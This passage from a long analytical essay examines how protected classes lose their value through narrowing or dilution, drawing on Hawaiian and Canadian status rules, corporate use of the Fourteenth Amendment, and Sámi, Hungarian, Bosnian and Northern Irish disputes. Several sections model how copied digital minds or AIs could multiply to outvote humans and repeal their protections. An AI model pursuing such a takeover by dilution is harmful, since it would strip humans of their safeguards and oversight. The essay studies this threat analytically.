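Congress has since relaxed the rule for inheriting a lease. Hawaii Free Press (2025) reports that in 1986 Congress approved lowering the required Hawaiian ancestry to one quarter for a leaseholder's spouse and children, and that Hawaii's legislature voted in 2017 to lower it to 1/32 for a wider group of relatives. The later change also needs the consent of Congress. New applicants must still be at least half Hawaiian. Native News Online's *A Proposed Federal Law Could Lower the Barrier* describes one of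 about 9,950 leaseholding families. All the leaseholder's children could inherit the land, but most and possibly all of her grandchildren could not. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Hawaiian Homes Commission Act, 1920* (1921) notes that the Act is now part of the state constitution. Putting a narrow definition in a constitution can therefore make it hard to correct.

The landowners' opposition is documented, and so is a bargain behind the Act. The Hawaii Independent's *A brief history of the Hawaiian Homelands program* says that Hawaiians agreed to let sugar growers and ranchers keep large, long leases in return for Republican votes. The historian J. Kēhaulani Kauanui argues that the ancestry rule was a way to avoid recognising Hawaiians' entitlement to the land. This is an inference about the rule's purpose, but the landowners' financial interest makes it plausible. The case is an imperfect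 analogy because Congress defined a narrow class at the start and did not expel existing leaseholders.

### Canada's second-generation cut-off

Canada's Indian Act decides which First Nations people have "status", a legal registration that gives access to federal services and benefits. In 1985, after the United Nations Human Rights Committee criticised the old rules in *Lovelace v. Canada*, Parliament passed Bill C-31. *Re-assessing the Population Impacts of Bill C-31* (2004) explains that the bill restored status mostly to women who had lost it by marrying men without status, and allowed many of their children to register for the first time. The bill also introduced a limit on inheriting status.

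Indigenous Services Canada's *Demographic Impacts of the Second-Generation Cut-off on the Registered Population* explains the limit. A person born after the change registers under section 6(1) if both parents are entitled, and under section 6(2) if only one is. Someone registered under section 6(2) can pass on status only by having children with another entitled person. For example, if a woman registered under section 6(1) has a son with a man who has no status, the son qualifies. If the son has a daughter with a woman who has no status, the daughter does not qualify. Grace Blake, a Gwichya Gwich'in delegate quoted in Bulowski (2026), *Proposed changes to second generation cut-off are in Liberals’ hands*, says that such a child can lose health benefits, school funding, treaty recognition and a place on the band list.

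Statistics Canada projects that about 1,702,300 people would have status in 2066 if anyone with one entitled parent could register, compared with 1,315,200 under the present cut-off. These figures come from the medium scenario in Indigenous Services Canada's *Demographic projections of the effect of the removal of the second-generation cut-off*. The difference is 387,100 people, with a range of 304,500 to 438,400 across the three scenarios. Even with the cut-off, the registered population would grow from about 1,164,800 in 2029. A class can thus exclude many descendants of its members while it grows, which makes the exclusion easy to overlook.

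Canadian officials have sometimes stated their aims openly, so there is direct evidence of the intent behind the older policy. In 1920 Duncan Campbell Scott, who ran the Department of Indian Affairs, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted to get rid of the "Indian problem". He was defending a bill that let the government take away people's Indian status without their consent, and he said the policy would continue until every Indian had been absorbed into the body politic.

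The evidence about 1985 is weaker. In a Senate of Canada debate in December 2025, a senator said the cut-off was a means of assimilation and that lawmakers at the time knew what it would do. But some First Nations leaders had warned in 1985 that a sudden increase in registrations would strain their communities' resources and bring in many people with no cultural ties to them. The government may have wanted to meet those concerns, save money, assimilate people, or do some mixture of these, but the cut-off excludes the same grandchildren whatever the motive.

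Parliament is now considering whether to remove the second-generation cut-off. The government introduced Bill S-2 in the Senate in May 2025, mainly to address status that families had lost under the older policy. Senators added a one-parent rule that would take effect 12 months after the bill became law. All four opposition parties supported the change in February 2026, but the governing Liberals wanted more consultation. In July, the responsible minister, Mandy Gull-Masty, said the cut-off must end and promised to push for separate legislation by the end of the year (Murray, 2026, *ISC Minister Pushing to curb Second-Generation Cut-Off Legislation*).

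On 22 October, Liberal members of a House of Commons committee voted against starting a detailed review of the bill. In the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs' press release *Carney Government Regresses on Women's Rights* (2026), the campaigner Sharon McIvor accuses the government of continuing its predecessors' effort to eliminate the "Indian problem". The vote shows that the Liberals delayed the bill, but not that they did so for this reason. The bill was still before the House in early November. According to Indigenous Services Canada's *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)*, the department may refuse applications from people affected by the cut-off without waiting for Parliament to decide, and they can apply again if the law changes.

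## How can new members make the protections worthless?

In 1985, some First Nations leaders feared that new registrations would strain their communities' resources. A digital majority could deliberately cause the same strain by adding many new members to the protected class.

New members weaken some protections but not others. A ban on torture protects a woman as well when she shares it with 100 billion others as when she shares it with ten, because one person's benefit from the ban doesn't reduce anyone else's. A share of a fund is a rival protection, which means it is worth less to each member as the class grows.

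Many rights are partly rival, meaning that protecting one member can leave less for the others. A right not to be killed takes nothing from other members, but providing the means of survival uses up food, medicine or electricity. Even a ban on torture needs police and judges, and a larger class has to share them.

### Money and priority

Suppose the clause sets aside a fixed amount B for N original members, so that each receives B/N. When M entrants join, each member receives B/(N + M), and the original members lose a fraction M/(N + M) of their payment. A fund of $10 trillion a year pays 10 billion humans $1,000 each. If 10 billion uploads join, everyone gets $500, and if 90 billion join, everyone gets $100. Shareholders suffer the same kind of loss when a company gives new shares to somebody else.

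A fund that receives a percentage of public revenue could grow with the population, but it would not grow when the legislature redefines "human". The uploads were already living in the country and paying tax before the legislature called them human, so M rises and B stays the same. The original members would break even if each entrant brought as much into the fund as an existing member took out, here $1,000 a year. If the fund receives 1% of revenue, each entrant would have to add $100,000 a year to the treasury's income.

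If the clause instead guaranteed each member a fixed sum, the cost would rise from $10 trillion to $100 trillion when 90 billion uploads joined, and the legislature would have a respectable reason to cut the sum. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds multiply until their wages barely cover their running costs, their claims on public money will be practically insatiable.

Priority can lose its value more suddenly than money. Suppose members of the class come first when electricity is short, and a damaged grid can supply 20 billion of them. If the class starts with 10 billion humans, all of them have power, and they still do after 10 billion entrants join. Beyond that point, each member's chance of having power is 20 billion divided by the size of the class. After 990 billion entrants have joined, the class has 1 trillion members and the chance is 2%. Humans might not object to the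 early admissions, because they would notice no loss until the grid reached its limit.

### Conflicts between members' rights

An upload in the class would have the same rights as a human but would need different things to enjoy them. Suppose the clause guarantees every member the means to stay alive. A human needs farmland, water and a heated home, while an upload needs computing power and electricity. If a town cannot provide for both, a judge cannot settle the dispute by citing the clause, because it protects both sides.

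The judge would probably compare their needs, and humans could do badly because they would probably need far more resources. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Humans could reasonably reply that an operator can pause an upload and restart it later, whereas a human without food dies. This argument should put humans first in a brief emergency, but it would be less persuasive in a permanent shortage, when a paused upload might never run again.

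Members' rights could also conflict over privacy. Anyone with a powerful enough computer could secretly imprison an upload inside it, so Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to monitor privately owned computers. Once uploads shared the humans' right not to be confined, a government could cite that right to justify searching every human's computer. To limit the intrusion, they suggest that a digital inspector could examine the machine, report any crime and then erase its memories of everything else.

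### Overloaded courts

Members also compete for the attention of whoever enforces the clause. Azad notes in *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement* that the US Supreme Court heard only 76 of the 6,305 appeals it received in its 2016–17 term, or 1.2%. If it had received ten times as many appeals and still heard 76, the share would have been 0.12%.

People who could not pay for good lawyers would probably lose the most. Azad cites a study that found that the small group of lawyers who specialise in Supreme Court cases filed more than half of their appeals between 2004 and 2012 for business corporations. Digital litigants could also have an advantage in speed. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that, given enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a year of legal work would take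 less than nine hours.

A government could clear the backlog of court cases by copying digital judges as easily as others copy digital litigants. Humans would then depend on judges from the digital majority.

### How many entrants could outvote the humans?

A shared veto is especially dangerous, because entrants who control it can abolish every other protection. Suppose the clause requires class consent, and repeal needs a share q of the votes in the class. All N humans vote against repeal and all M entrants vote for it. The entrants cast M/(N + M) of the votes, which is at least q once

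M ≥ qN/(1 − q).

The table applies this formula to 10 billion humans. The last column assumes that a thousand uploads join the class and that their number doubles every month.

| Share needed for repeal | Entrants needed | Months until the uploads reach that number |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 10 billion | 23.3 |
| two thirds | 20 billion | 24.3 |
| three quarters | 30 billion | 24.8 |
| nine tenths | 90 billion | 26.4 |

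Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% requires nine times as many entrants but delays repeal by only about three months. A 99% threshold would require 990 billion entrants and delay repeal by less than seven months compared with the 50% threshold. Slower copying would not help if digital minds already outnumbered humans by 100 to one, because the legislature could reach even the 99% threshold by declaring all of them human in a single statute.

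A high threshold also makes dilution harder to reverse. Humans who want to restore the old definition again need the votes of a share q of the class, so the entrants can block them once they have more than 1 − q of the votes, or M > (1 − q)N/q. That takes about 3.3 billion entrants when the threshold is three quarters, but only about 1.1 billion when it is nine tenths.

Some humans might side with the entrants. If a fraction h of humans supports repeal, and h is below q, the entrants need only

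M ≥ (q − h)N/(1 − q).

With a threshold of three quarters, repeal takes 22 billion entrants if a fifth of humans support it, and 10 billion if half do. For each human who changes sides, the majority needs four fewer entrants at that threshold, and ten fewer at nine tenths. If a human wants $10,000 for a vote, making copies is cheaper at the three-quarters threshold as long as each costs less than $2,500. Human abstentions would also help the majority if the threshold applies to votes cast. If only six billion humans vote, 18 billion entrants can reach three quarters instead of 30 billion.

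### Would entrants vote as a bloc?

These figures all assume that every entrant votes for repeal, which might be wrong. Bostrom and Shulman expect copies to share a motive when the original's goals do not refer to itself. For example, copies of an AI that wants the clause repealed would all want it repealed, but copies of an AI that wants to be rich itself might compete with one another. Uploads of millions of different people would probably disagree about as much as those people did.

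Suppose a fraction e of the entrants supports repeal and no human does. The requirement becomes

M ≥ qN/(e − q),

provided that e is greater than q. With a threshold of three quarters, the majority needs 50 billion entrants if 90% of them favour repeal, and 150 billion if 80% do. If 75% or fewer favour it, repeal fails however many join. A supermajority rule is therefore a poor defence against copies of one obedient mind but a good one against a large number of independent minds.

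Entrants would also have a selfish reason to keep the clause, because an upload that receives money from the human fund would lose it if the fund closed. Entrants might prefer to run the fund for their own benefit, as outsiders have sometimes done with institutions created for real minorities. Humans would then keep a small payment but lose control of the fund. A majority that wanted outright repeal would do better to admit minds it had made to support repeal.

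New members who sided with the humans could strengthen the clause. If repeal requires three quarters of the vote, a digital majority could ordinarily achieve it by buying 7.5 billion human votes. If 3.4 billion loyal uploads joined, repeal would fail even if every human sold their vote. But those uploads could also prevent humans from changing the clause if it no longer suited them.

That loyalty might not last. Bostrom and Shulman point out that attackers could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy. If the 3.4 billion loyal uploads were copies of one person, an argument or malicious code that made one of them disloyal might work on all of them.

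### Combining narrowing and dilution

The number of entrants needed to outvote the humans in the class is proportional to how many humans remain, so narrowing the class makes dilution easier. With a threshold of three quarters, it takes 30 billion entrants to outvote 10 billion members. After ten successive cuts of a tenth each, about 3.5 billion members remain, and about 10.5 billion entrants are enough.

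Narrowing the protected class gives the entrants a smaller target, but this would bring repeal forward by only about six weeks if their number doubles every month. The effect is much larger if the law limits admissions. At one billion entrants a year, repeal would come after ten and a half years instead of 30.

Members who profited from the cuts would not keep their gains for long. A $10 trillion fund would pay each of them about $2,860 at first, but only about $710 once 10.5 billion entrants had joined. The entrants could then vote to abolish the fund.

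The majority could also dilute the class with uploads and then narrow it. Once 30 billion uploads held three quarters of the class's votes, they could consent on its behalf to a narrower definition, such as one requiring members to pass a memory test that almost no biological brain could pass. Humans would then lose their membership through the consent procedure meant to protect them.

### Corporations and the Fourteenth Amendment

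American corporations have extensively used a protection that Congress wrote for a vulnerable group. The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868 to protect freed slaves, forbids states to deprive any "person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law, or to deny any person the equal protection of the laws. In *We the Corporations*, Winkler (2018) reports that between 1868 and 1912 the Supreme Court decided 28 cases under the amendment on the rights of African Americans and 312 on the rights of corporations. Azad gives the total as 604, so corporations accounted for 52% of the cases and African Americans for less than 5%. Azad also says that corporations won most of their cases, while African Americans lost most of theirs.

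In 1882 Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had sat on the committee that drafted the amendment, represented the Southern Pacific Railroad before the Supreme Court. He said the committee had changed "citizens" to "persons" to include corporations, and he produced an unpublished journal as evidence. Winkler says the committee never made this change. The parties settled before the Court could rule.

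The same railroad won *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* in 1886 on a narrow point of tax law. The court reporter, a former railroad president, added a note to the published decision that quoted the chief justice as saying all the justices thought the amendment applied to corporations. Later judges cited the case as if the Court had ruled on the question. Atkinson (2022), in *Frankenstein's Baby*, suggests a less sinister explanation for the remark. Federal judges in California had spent a decade extending equal protection to Chinese immigrants and to corporations, so the justices may have thought the matter was settled.

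Beermann (2018), in *Corporate Personhood and the History of the Rights of Corporations*, asks whether corporations crowded out Black litigants, and Winkler replies in *The Long History of Corporate Rights* (2018) that "there is reason to suspect" they did. But the Court had begun to read the Fourteenth Amendment narrowly long before *Santa Clara*. The Federal Judicial Center traces the narrow reading to the *Slaughter-House Cases* of 1873, in which the Court rejected a claim by butchers in New Orleans. Huhn (2009), in *The Legacy of Slaughterhouse, Bradwell, and Cruikshank*, describes how that decision and two others by 1876 restricted liberty, equality and Congress's power to protect civil rights. In *Cruikshank*, the last of the three, the Court threw out the convictions of white men who had taken part in a massacre of Black men in Louisiana.

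Historians have found other causes of the neglect. Eric Foner, in *The Supreme Court and the History of Reconstruction*, describes a national retreat from Reconstruction, the effort to rebuild the South with equal rights for freed slaves. Americans increasingly wanted a weaker federal government, and the Court played a crucial part in the retreat. Pamela Brandwein puts more of the blame on Congress, which she thinks failed to use the powers the Court had left it. The Court also had much less freedom to refuse appeals than it has now, so a railroad's case might make a Black plaintiff wait longer but seldom prevented the plaintiff from being heard.

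Corporate cases sometimes helped minorities. The Court ruled for a Chinese laundry owner in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* on the same day it decided *Santa Clara*. Atkinson shows that the same lawyers brought both cases, and *Yick Wo* later became a foundation of civil rights law. Beermann describes a company, owned by a former slave, that opened an amusement park for Black visitors near Richmond, Virginia, in 1906. White neighbours sued because the deed to the land prohibited its sale to people "of African descent". Virginia's highest court ruled for the company, reasoning that a corporation has no race.

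Atkinson also identifies a harm that case counts don't measure. Corporate lawyers compared shareholders with persecuted minorities, which encouraged judges to read equal protection as requiring the same treatment for everyone, however powerful. This made the amendment less useful against existing inequality. A human-protection clause could lose its purpose in a similar way. If uploads sued as equal members of the class, a judge might strike down a food subsidy for discriminating against members who do not eat.

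### How good is the analogy?

O'Keefe (2018), in *On the (in)applicability of corporate rights cases to digital minds*, doubts that the history of corporate rights can guide efforts to win rights for digital minds. Drawing on Winkler, he argues that judges usually protected corporations because the shareholders already had rights. Digital minds generally have no shareholders or other members whose rights they could borrow, so he thinks animal protection laws are probably the best precedent. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) favors treating AI as a tool, but also points to animal cases for situations where courts regard an AI as more independent.

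Other legal scholars support O'Keefe's account of the cases. Blair and Pollman (2015), in *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights*, find that the Supreme Court has long derived corporations' rights from the people associated in them. Ruth Bloch and Naomi Lamoreaux, writing for the American Historical Association (2014), add that the Court traditionally protected business corporations' property but, with a few exceptions such as newspapers, not their liberty. This history is evidence of how new members can change the use and meaning of a right, but because corporations still cannot vote, it provides no example of new members outvoting the original ones.

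Boyle is more willing to use the comparison with corporations. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Line We Are Compelled to Confront*, he told an audience that rights for machines are less absurd than they sound, because the law already gives rights to corporations. He and O'Keefe are discussing whether digital minds could gain rights, whereas dilution concerns what happens to the original members afterwards. O'Keefe's objection does not rule out dilution, since a digital majority could admit new members by statute without relying on the corporate cases.

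His objection is also weaker for uploads than for AIs built from scratch, because an upload could claim to be a human who already belonged to the class. A company might also try a more direct version of the old corporate argument. If a human shareholder owned a firm staffed by a million digital minds, the firm could claim the shareholder's protections for its own property, including the servers that run its staff.

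## What happened when outsiders entered real minorities' institutions?

Disputes in Finland, Hungary, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Northern Ireland show more directly than the corporate cases how new voters can affect a protected group. In each place, the law gave a community its own elected body, reserved seat or separate vote, and people whom much of the community considered outsiders came to share in it. That label is disputed, above all in Finland, where the people concerned say they are Sámi.

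### Finland's Sámi Parliament

The Sámi are an indigenous people of northern Finland, Sweden, Norway and Russia. Finland's constitution gives them self-government over their language and culture in their homeland, and they elect a 21-member Sámi Parliament every four years. National authorities must negotiate with it about mining, state land, Sámi-language teaching and similar matters, but can proceed without its agreement. About 10,000 Sámi live in Finland, and the electoral roll had about 6,000 names when the dispute reached the United Nations.

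Until 2025, applicants for the roll had to consider themselves Sámi and also meet one of three objective tests:

- the applicant, a parent or a grandparent had learned Sámi as a first language;
- the applicant had an ancestor whom an official land, tax or population register listed as a mountain, forest or fishing "Lapp", an old name for the Sámi;
- a parent was on the roll, or could have been.

The second test caused most of the trouble. The Sámi Parliament's *The Parliament of Finland has passed the amendment* says that the Sámi Parliament never accepted this test, because the registers recorded people's livelihoods, not their ethnicity. Finns who fished or herded reindeer in the north might pay the same tax. The law also set no limit on how distant the ancestor could be. Opponents of the test cited a mathematician's estimate that about 512,000 living people descend from "Lapp" taxpayers,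 roughly 85 times the number of voters. Most of them had never applied, and many probably don't think of themselves as Sámi, so the figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

The Sámi Parliament's election committee decided applications to join the electoral roll. People it rejected could appeal to the Sámi Parliament's executive board and then to the Supreme Administrative Court, Finland's highest court for disputes with public authorities. Until 2011 the court and the Sámi Parliament agreed that an old register entry was not enough by itself to qualify someone. That year the court admitted four people whom the Sámi Parliament had rejected. Hundreds more applied before the 2015 election, and 182 of those rejected went to court. On 30 September 2015, with four days of voting left, the court ordered the Sámi Parliament to add 93 of them to the roll.

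In most of these rulings the court relied on an "overall consideration" of the applicant's circumstances, including how strongly the person identified as Sámi. Tiina Sanila-Aikio, then president of the Sámi Parliament, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose independent experts hear complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2019) records some of her examples. In one case, she said, the court agreed that a woman met none of the objective tests but admitted her because of her devotion to Sámi language and culture. In another, it admitted one of two siblings and rejected the other, although they had the same family history and differed only in how they described their identity.

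The 93 entrants made up about 1.5% of the roll, but very few votes can decide a seat. One member won in 2015 with 81 votes, according to a second complaint, from Klemetti Käkkäläjärvi and 24 others, which the UN Human Rights Committee decided at the same time. If all 93 had voted for the same candidate, they could have filled one of the 21 seats, almost 5% of the total. Nobody knows how they voted, because the ballot is secret. One person who had joined the roll through a court ruling won a seat, and Sanila-Aikio estimated that changes to the roll had decided at least two seats.

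She also told the committee that the new members made the Sámi Parliament more divided and slower to act. She said this helped the national government pass a forestry law over Sámi objections and sign a treaty with Norway that restricted Sámi fishing on the river Teno. The link is hard to prove. The national parliament's constitutional committee found that the government had partly disregarded its duty to consult the Sámi about the treaty, and the government could have done the same if the Sámi Parliament had been united.

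In November 2015 the executive board tried to reverse the result by calling a new election using the roll from August, before the 93 joined. The court overruled the board in January 2016 because the earlier rulings were binding, and the Sámi Parliament had to pay €11,645 towards its opponents' legal costs.

### Why the UN committee counted dilution as harm

Finland argued that the rulings had not harmed Sanila-Aikio directly, because she could still vote and the new voters could choose any candidate they liked. The harm would have been hard to see if the committee had considered only her own ballot, since adding 93 voters to 6,000 reduces the weight of each vote by about 1.5%.

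The committee instead reasoned from the purpose of the Sámi Parliament. Finland uses the parliament to give the Sámi an effective say in decisions that affect them, so it can protect Sámi language and culture properly only if the parliament represents the Sámi. The committee reasoned that members of an indigenous people exercise this kind of political right together, so a state that dilutes the group's vote may injure every member. Sanila-Aikio therefore did not have to show that she had personally lost an election. Humans whose protected class had just admitted many uploads could make the same argument before the entrants had voted on anything.

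The committee did not decide the case on dilution alone. Citing *Lovelace v. Canada*, it accepted that a minority may need a definition of its members to survive, but it required voting rules to have a reasonable and objective justification. It found that the court had abandoned the interpretation shared with the Sámi and, in most cases, had not required applicants to meet any of the objective criteria. Finland had therefore violated Sanila-Aikio's right to take part in public affairs, read together with the rights of minorities and the right of peoples to self-determination. The committee told Finland to review the definition, but it had no power to remove anybody from the roll.

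Olivier de Frouville, a committee member who agreed with this result, still had doubts about the evidence. He wrote that the committee's earlier decision to hear the case had not shown how the entrants significantly changed the electorate, let alone how they changed the work of the Sámi Parliament. He thought the final decision corrected this by focusing on the Sámi's right to decide their own membership. He also took seriously the figure of 512,000 potential applicants and the complainants' claim that anti-Sámi organisations were helping non-Sámi people to apply.

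### The court's defence

The Finnish court had some international support when it began to relax the rule. In 2009 another UN body, the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, had called Finland's definition of a Sámi "too restrictive" and wanted the state to give more weight to how people identified themselves. But in 2012 it criticised the court for giving too little weight to the Sámi people's right to decide their own membership.

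After the Human Rights Committee published its views in February 2019, the Sámi Parliament's board asked the Supreme Administrative Court of Finland to annul some of the court's old rulings. *ECLI:FI:KHO:2019:90* (2019) concerns a father admitted in 2011 and his daughter and son, admitted in 2015. The judges refused by a vote of 3–1–1. They denied that they had ignored the objective tests, and said they had used an overall evaluation when an applicant's ancestor appeared in a register from before 1875, the date mentioned when the law was drafted, or when the evidence about a grandparent's language was incomplete.

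This defence has some merit. The law set no earliest date for a register entry, so someone with an ancestor listed in 1750 arguably met the second test as written, and the court required more evidence than the law did. But this does not explain why the court treated two siblings with the same ancestors differently.

The court also had a procedural reason to refuse annulment. Finnish law allows annulment if a court clearly misapplied the law as it stood at the time, and the judges said that until 2019 UN bodies had been inconsistent about self-identification and acceptance by the group. They accepted that the Human Rights Committee had since clarified international law, but did not apply that clarification to the decisions from 2011 and 2015.

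The board lost the case over a second application for a different reason. The Supreme Administrative Court of Finland's *ECLI:FI:KHO:2019:89* (2019) concerned an applicant whose great-grandmother had probably spoken Sámi as her first language. The applicant's mother could therefore have joined the roll, which satisfied the third test. The UN committee's objection to overall consideration did not apply, because the court had not used overall consideration in this case.

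### The repeat election

The people whom the court had admitted remained entitled to vote, although the UN committee had rejected the reasoning behind most of the rulings. But the Sámi Parliament's election bodies left many of them off the roll for the October 2023 election. In March 2024, the court ordered the parliament to add 65 people and repeat the whole election. Arctic Today's *Sámi Parliament in Finland prepares for repeat election* quotes the court's reasoning that the mistake must have influenced the result, given the number of people omitted. The Saami Council, which represents Sámi across the four countries, counts 72 people in *Finland renews human rights violations* and calls the decisions "a stark example of colonial dominance".

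Other Finnish authorities were more sympathetic to the election officials. The Sámi Parliament (2025) reports that a prosecutor closed a criminal investigation in May 2025 because the officials had acceptable grounds for their decisions. The Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Reprimands to the Sámi Parliament and its Executive Board and legal secretary* (2026) finds that the officials broke the law by disregarding final judgments, but treats their reliance on UN recommendations as a mitigating factor. Obeying the court would have meant keeping voters whom the UN committee thought the court had admitted on unlawful grounds.

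Voting in the repeat election ran from 3 June to 1 July 2024. Two of the 35 candidates, Kari Kyrö and Paavo Riihitammela, had joined the roll because of the court's ruling (The Barents Observer, *Sámi Parliament repeat election started*, 2024). Riihitammela was due to enter the Sámi Parliament two years later, when Anni Koivisto gave up her seat for a job on its staff (Katermaa, *Anni Koivisto luopuu saamelaiskäräjien jäsenyydestään*, 2026). Meanwhile, all the members of the Sámi Parliament's board had filed a new complaint with the Human Rights Committee about the 2024 rulings.

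### The 2025 law

Only Finland's national parliament could change the definition, and it took more than a decade to do so. The government withdrew a bill in March 2015 when it became clear that the national parliament would reject its wording. The reform passed only under a fourth government, when the national parliament approved it by 150 votes to 27 on 19 June 2025. The Sámi Parliament had backed the proposal by 15 votes to 3 in 2022, and its president, Pirita Näkkäläjärvi, later said the reform would not have happened without international human rights treaties.

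Finland's 2025 amendment to the Sámi Parliament Act (*Laki saamelaiskäräjistä annetun lain muuttamisesta*, Suomen säädöskokoelma) removes the register test. Applicants must still consider themselves Sámi. They must also have learned Sámi as a first language, have a parent, grandparent or great-grandparent who did, or have a parent who was on the roll for an election held in 2027 or later.

Because of the 2027 date, the children of earlier entrants can't rely on a parent's old registration. Existing voters don't have to apply again, but the election committee must leave out anyone who fails the new tests, so the law removes some entrants as well as closing the route they used. Others can stay, probably including the person in KHO 2019:89, whose great-grandmother's first language was Sámi and who would now qualify through language alone.

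Parents on the roll can also pass eligibility to their children indefinitely. A woman whose great-grandmother spoke Sámi could join the roll in 2027, and her daughter could later join through her, even though the last native speaker in the family lived four generations earlier. The Saami Council's *Statement on the Reform of the Sámi Parliament Act* supports the reform but objects to counting great-grandparents, because such a distant speaker does not ensure a living connection to the culture.

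A new appeals board will hear disputes before they reach the Supreme Administrative Court. Its chair and one other member must be qualified to serve as judges, and two more members are experts in the subject. The government appoints the board for six years on the Sámi Parliament's proposal. Board members need not be on the electoral roll, but people who sit in the Sámi Parliament, run its elections or work for it cannot join. Anyone who loses before the board can go to the court only if the court agrees to hear the case.

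Eye on the Arctic's *Finland’s Sámi Parliament Act reform clears key hurdle* reports that the new rules decide who may vote and stand for election, and no longer purport to decide who is Sámi. That distinction may not comfort people who lose the right to vote. Riihitammela said before the repeat election that language alone does not define identity, and that removing the register test would discriminate against thousands of Sámi. Kyrö thought the new test would harm the Inari Sámi, one of the smaller Sámi groups. Of the 29 candidates who gave their views to the Finnish broadcaster Yle, 18 supported the reform, seven opposed it and four took neither side.

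Their strongest argument is that a language test can exclude people because their families were assimilated first. Some Forest Sámi communities in Finland had stopped speaking their own language by the end of the 19th century, partly under pressure to adopt Finnish ways. The Saami Council replies that officials also classified Finns and settlers as "Lapps", and that nobody has suggested a better sign of connection to the culture than the language a family spoke.

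Finnish institutions have left room to correct the law. The Ombudsman's office asked the justice ministry to consider assessing how to protect the rights of the Forest and Inari Sámi. The Parliament of Finland's *Riksdagens svar RSv 82/2025 rd* (2025) requires the government to monitor how the law affects different groups and to propose changes promptly if necessary. The 2027 election will be the first under the new rules. Applications closed at the end of September 2026, and the election committee has until 31 December to confirm the roll, so it is too early to say how many people the law has excluded.

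### Jászladány, Hungary

In Jászladány, a small town east of Budapest, outsiders took over an institution that had a veto. Hungary's 1993 minorities law let communities elect local "minority self-governments", whose consent town councils needed for some decisions about education. Around 2001 Jászladány's council wanted to let a private foundation run a school in part of the municipal school building. The foundation would charge fees that many Roma families could not afford. The Roma self-government refused consent because it expected the plan to separate Roma children from the others.

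Any local voter could take part in minority elections, and candidates did not have to prove that they belonged to the minority. In October 2002 non-Roma voters elected non-Roma candidates, including the mayor's wife, to most of the seats in the Roma self-government. The new members still had the legal power to veto the school, but they approved it, and it opened the following year.

The open election had a serious justification. After the Second World War, officials used census answers about language and nationality to choose which ethnic Germans to expel from Hungary. Many Hungarians therefore opposed official lists of minorities, and the law let people decide whether to declare an ethnic identity. Supporters of the school could also say that they had broken no election rule and wanted better education for local children, but it is hard to see why that aim required control of the Roma self-government,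 except to remove its objection.

In 2005 the Hungarian parliament limited voting to people who registered as members of the minority, and required candidates to be nominated by minority organisations. About 200,000 people registered for the 2006 elections, more than half of them as Roma. The new rules prevented a whole town from voting in a minority election by default, but they did not stop determined impostors, because officials had to accept applicants' own statements of their identity. The ombudsman for minorities continued to report abuses.

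Another law now allows a local minority election only where enough residents claimed that identity in the last census. Impostors could still lie on the census, but they would have to organise well before the election. Reports of candidates with no real connection to the minority they claim have continued. Hungary's Supreme Court ruled in 2011, eight years after the school in Jászladány opened, that the arrangement there had unlawfully segregated Roma pupils. By then, many of the affected children had left primary school.

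### Bosnia's Croat presidency seat

The peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 created a presidency of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. Voters in Republika Srpska, one of the country's two main regions, elect the Serb. Voters in the other region, the Federation, elect both the Bosniak and the Croat. Each Federation voter marks one name on a ballot that lists candidates from both groups, and the leading candidate from each group wins. Candidates declare their ethnicity but voters do not, so a Bosniak can vote for a Croat candidate. In the 2013 census, Bosniaks made up about 70% of the Federation's population and Croats about 22%.

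Željko Komšić, a Croat who campaigns for a state based on equal citizens instead of ethnic groups, won the Croat seat in 2006, 2010, 2018 and 2022. Divisions among his opponents helped him win the first time. He received about 116,000 votes, while the candidates of the main Croat party, the HDZ, and a party that had split from it received about 130,000 combined. In 2010 he won about 337,000 votes, roughly three times as many as the HDZ candidate.

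Because the ballot is secret, no one can know exactly who supported Komšić, but the 2010 totals are hard to explain unless many non-Croats voted for him. Croat candidates together received about 556,000 votes. The 2013 census counted only about 498,000 Croats in the Federation, including children, and well under two thirds of registered voters voted in the 2010 election. Bosniak candidates received only about 467,000 votes, although there were three Bosniaks for every Croat. Komšić has also done badly in towns where almost everyone is Croat.

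His supporters reply that he is a Croat, that he won under the published rules, and that the constitution makes the whole Federation his electorate. They can also argue that checking voters' ethnicity would make an already discriminatory system worse. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Sejdić and Finci* (2009) that Bosnia violates the rights of Jews and Roma by barring them from the presidency. A separate roll of Croat voters would not remove that bar, and it might make it even harder for Bosnians of mixed or no declared ethnicity to take part.

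The seat gives its holder control over a veto. If the Croat member declares that a presidency decision would destroy a vital interest of the Federation, the Croat delegates in the Federation's upper house can block it by a two-thirds vote. Only the Croat member can start this procedure, so Bosniak voters who choose that member can affect whether the Croat delegates get to vote.

Croat parties have called for a new election law since Komšić's first victories. After he won again in 2018, the HDZ would not agree to a new Federation government without changes to the law, and the old government stayed in office for the full four-year term. The HDZ has proposed giving more weight to votes from areas where many Croats live, but Bosnian politicians have not agreed on a new system for the presidency.

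In October 2026 Darijana Filipović of the HDZ won the Croat seat. Komšić could not stand because the constitution allows only two consecutive terms. Filipović's victory shows that Croat parties can win under the single ballot, as the HDZ also did in 2014. Bosniak voters could still decide the result next time if they agree on a Croat candidate and give up their say over the Bosniak seat.

### Northern Ireland's community designations

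Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly describe themselves as nationalist, unionist or "other". Nationalists generally want a united Ireland, and unionists want Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom. In 2001 the First Minister and deputy First Minister needed the support of a majority of the whole Assembly, of nationalists and of unionists, so each community could veto the other's choice.

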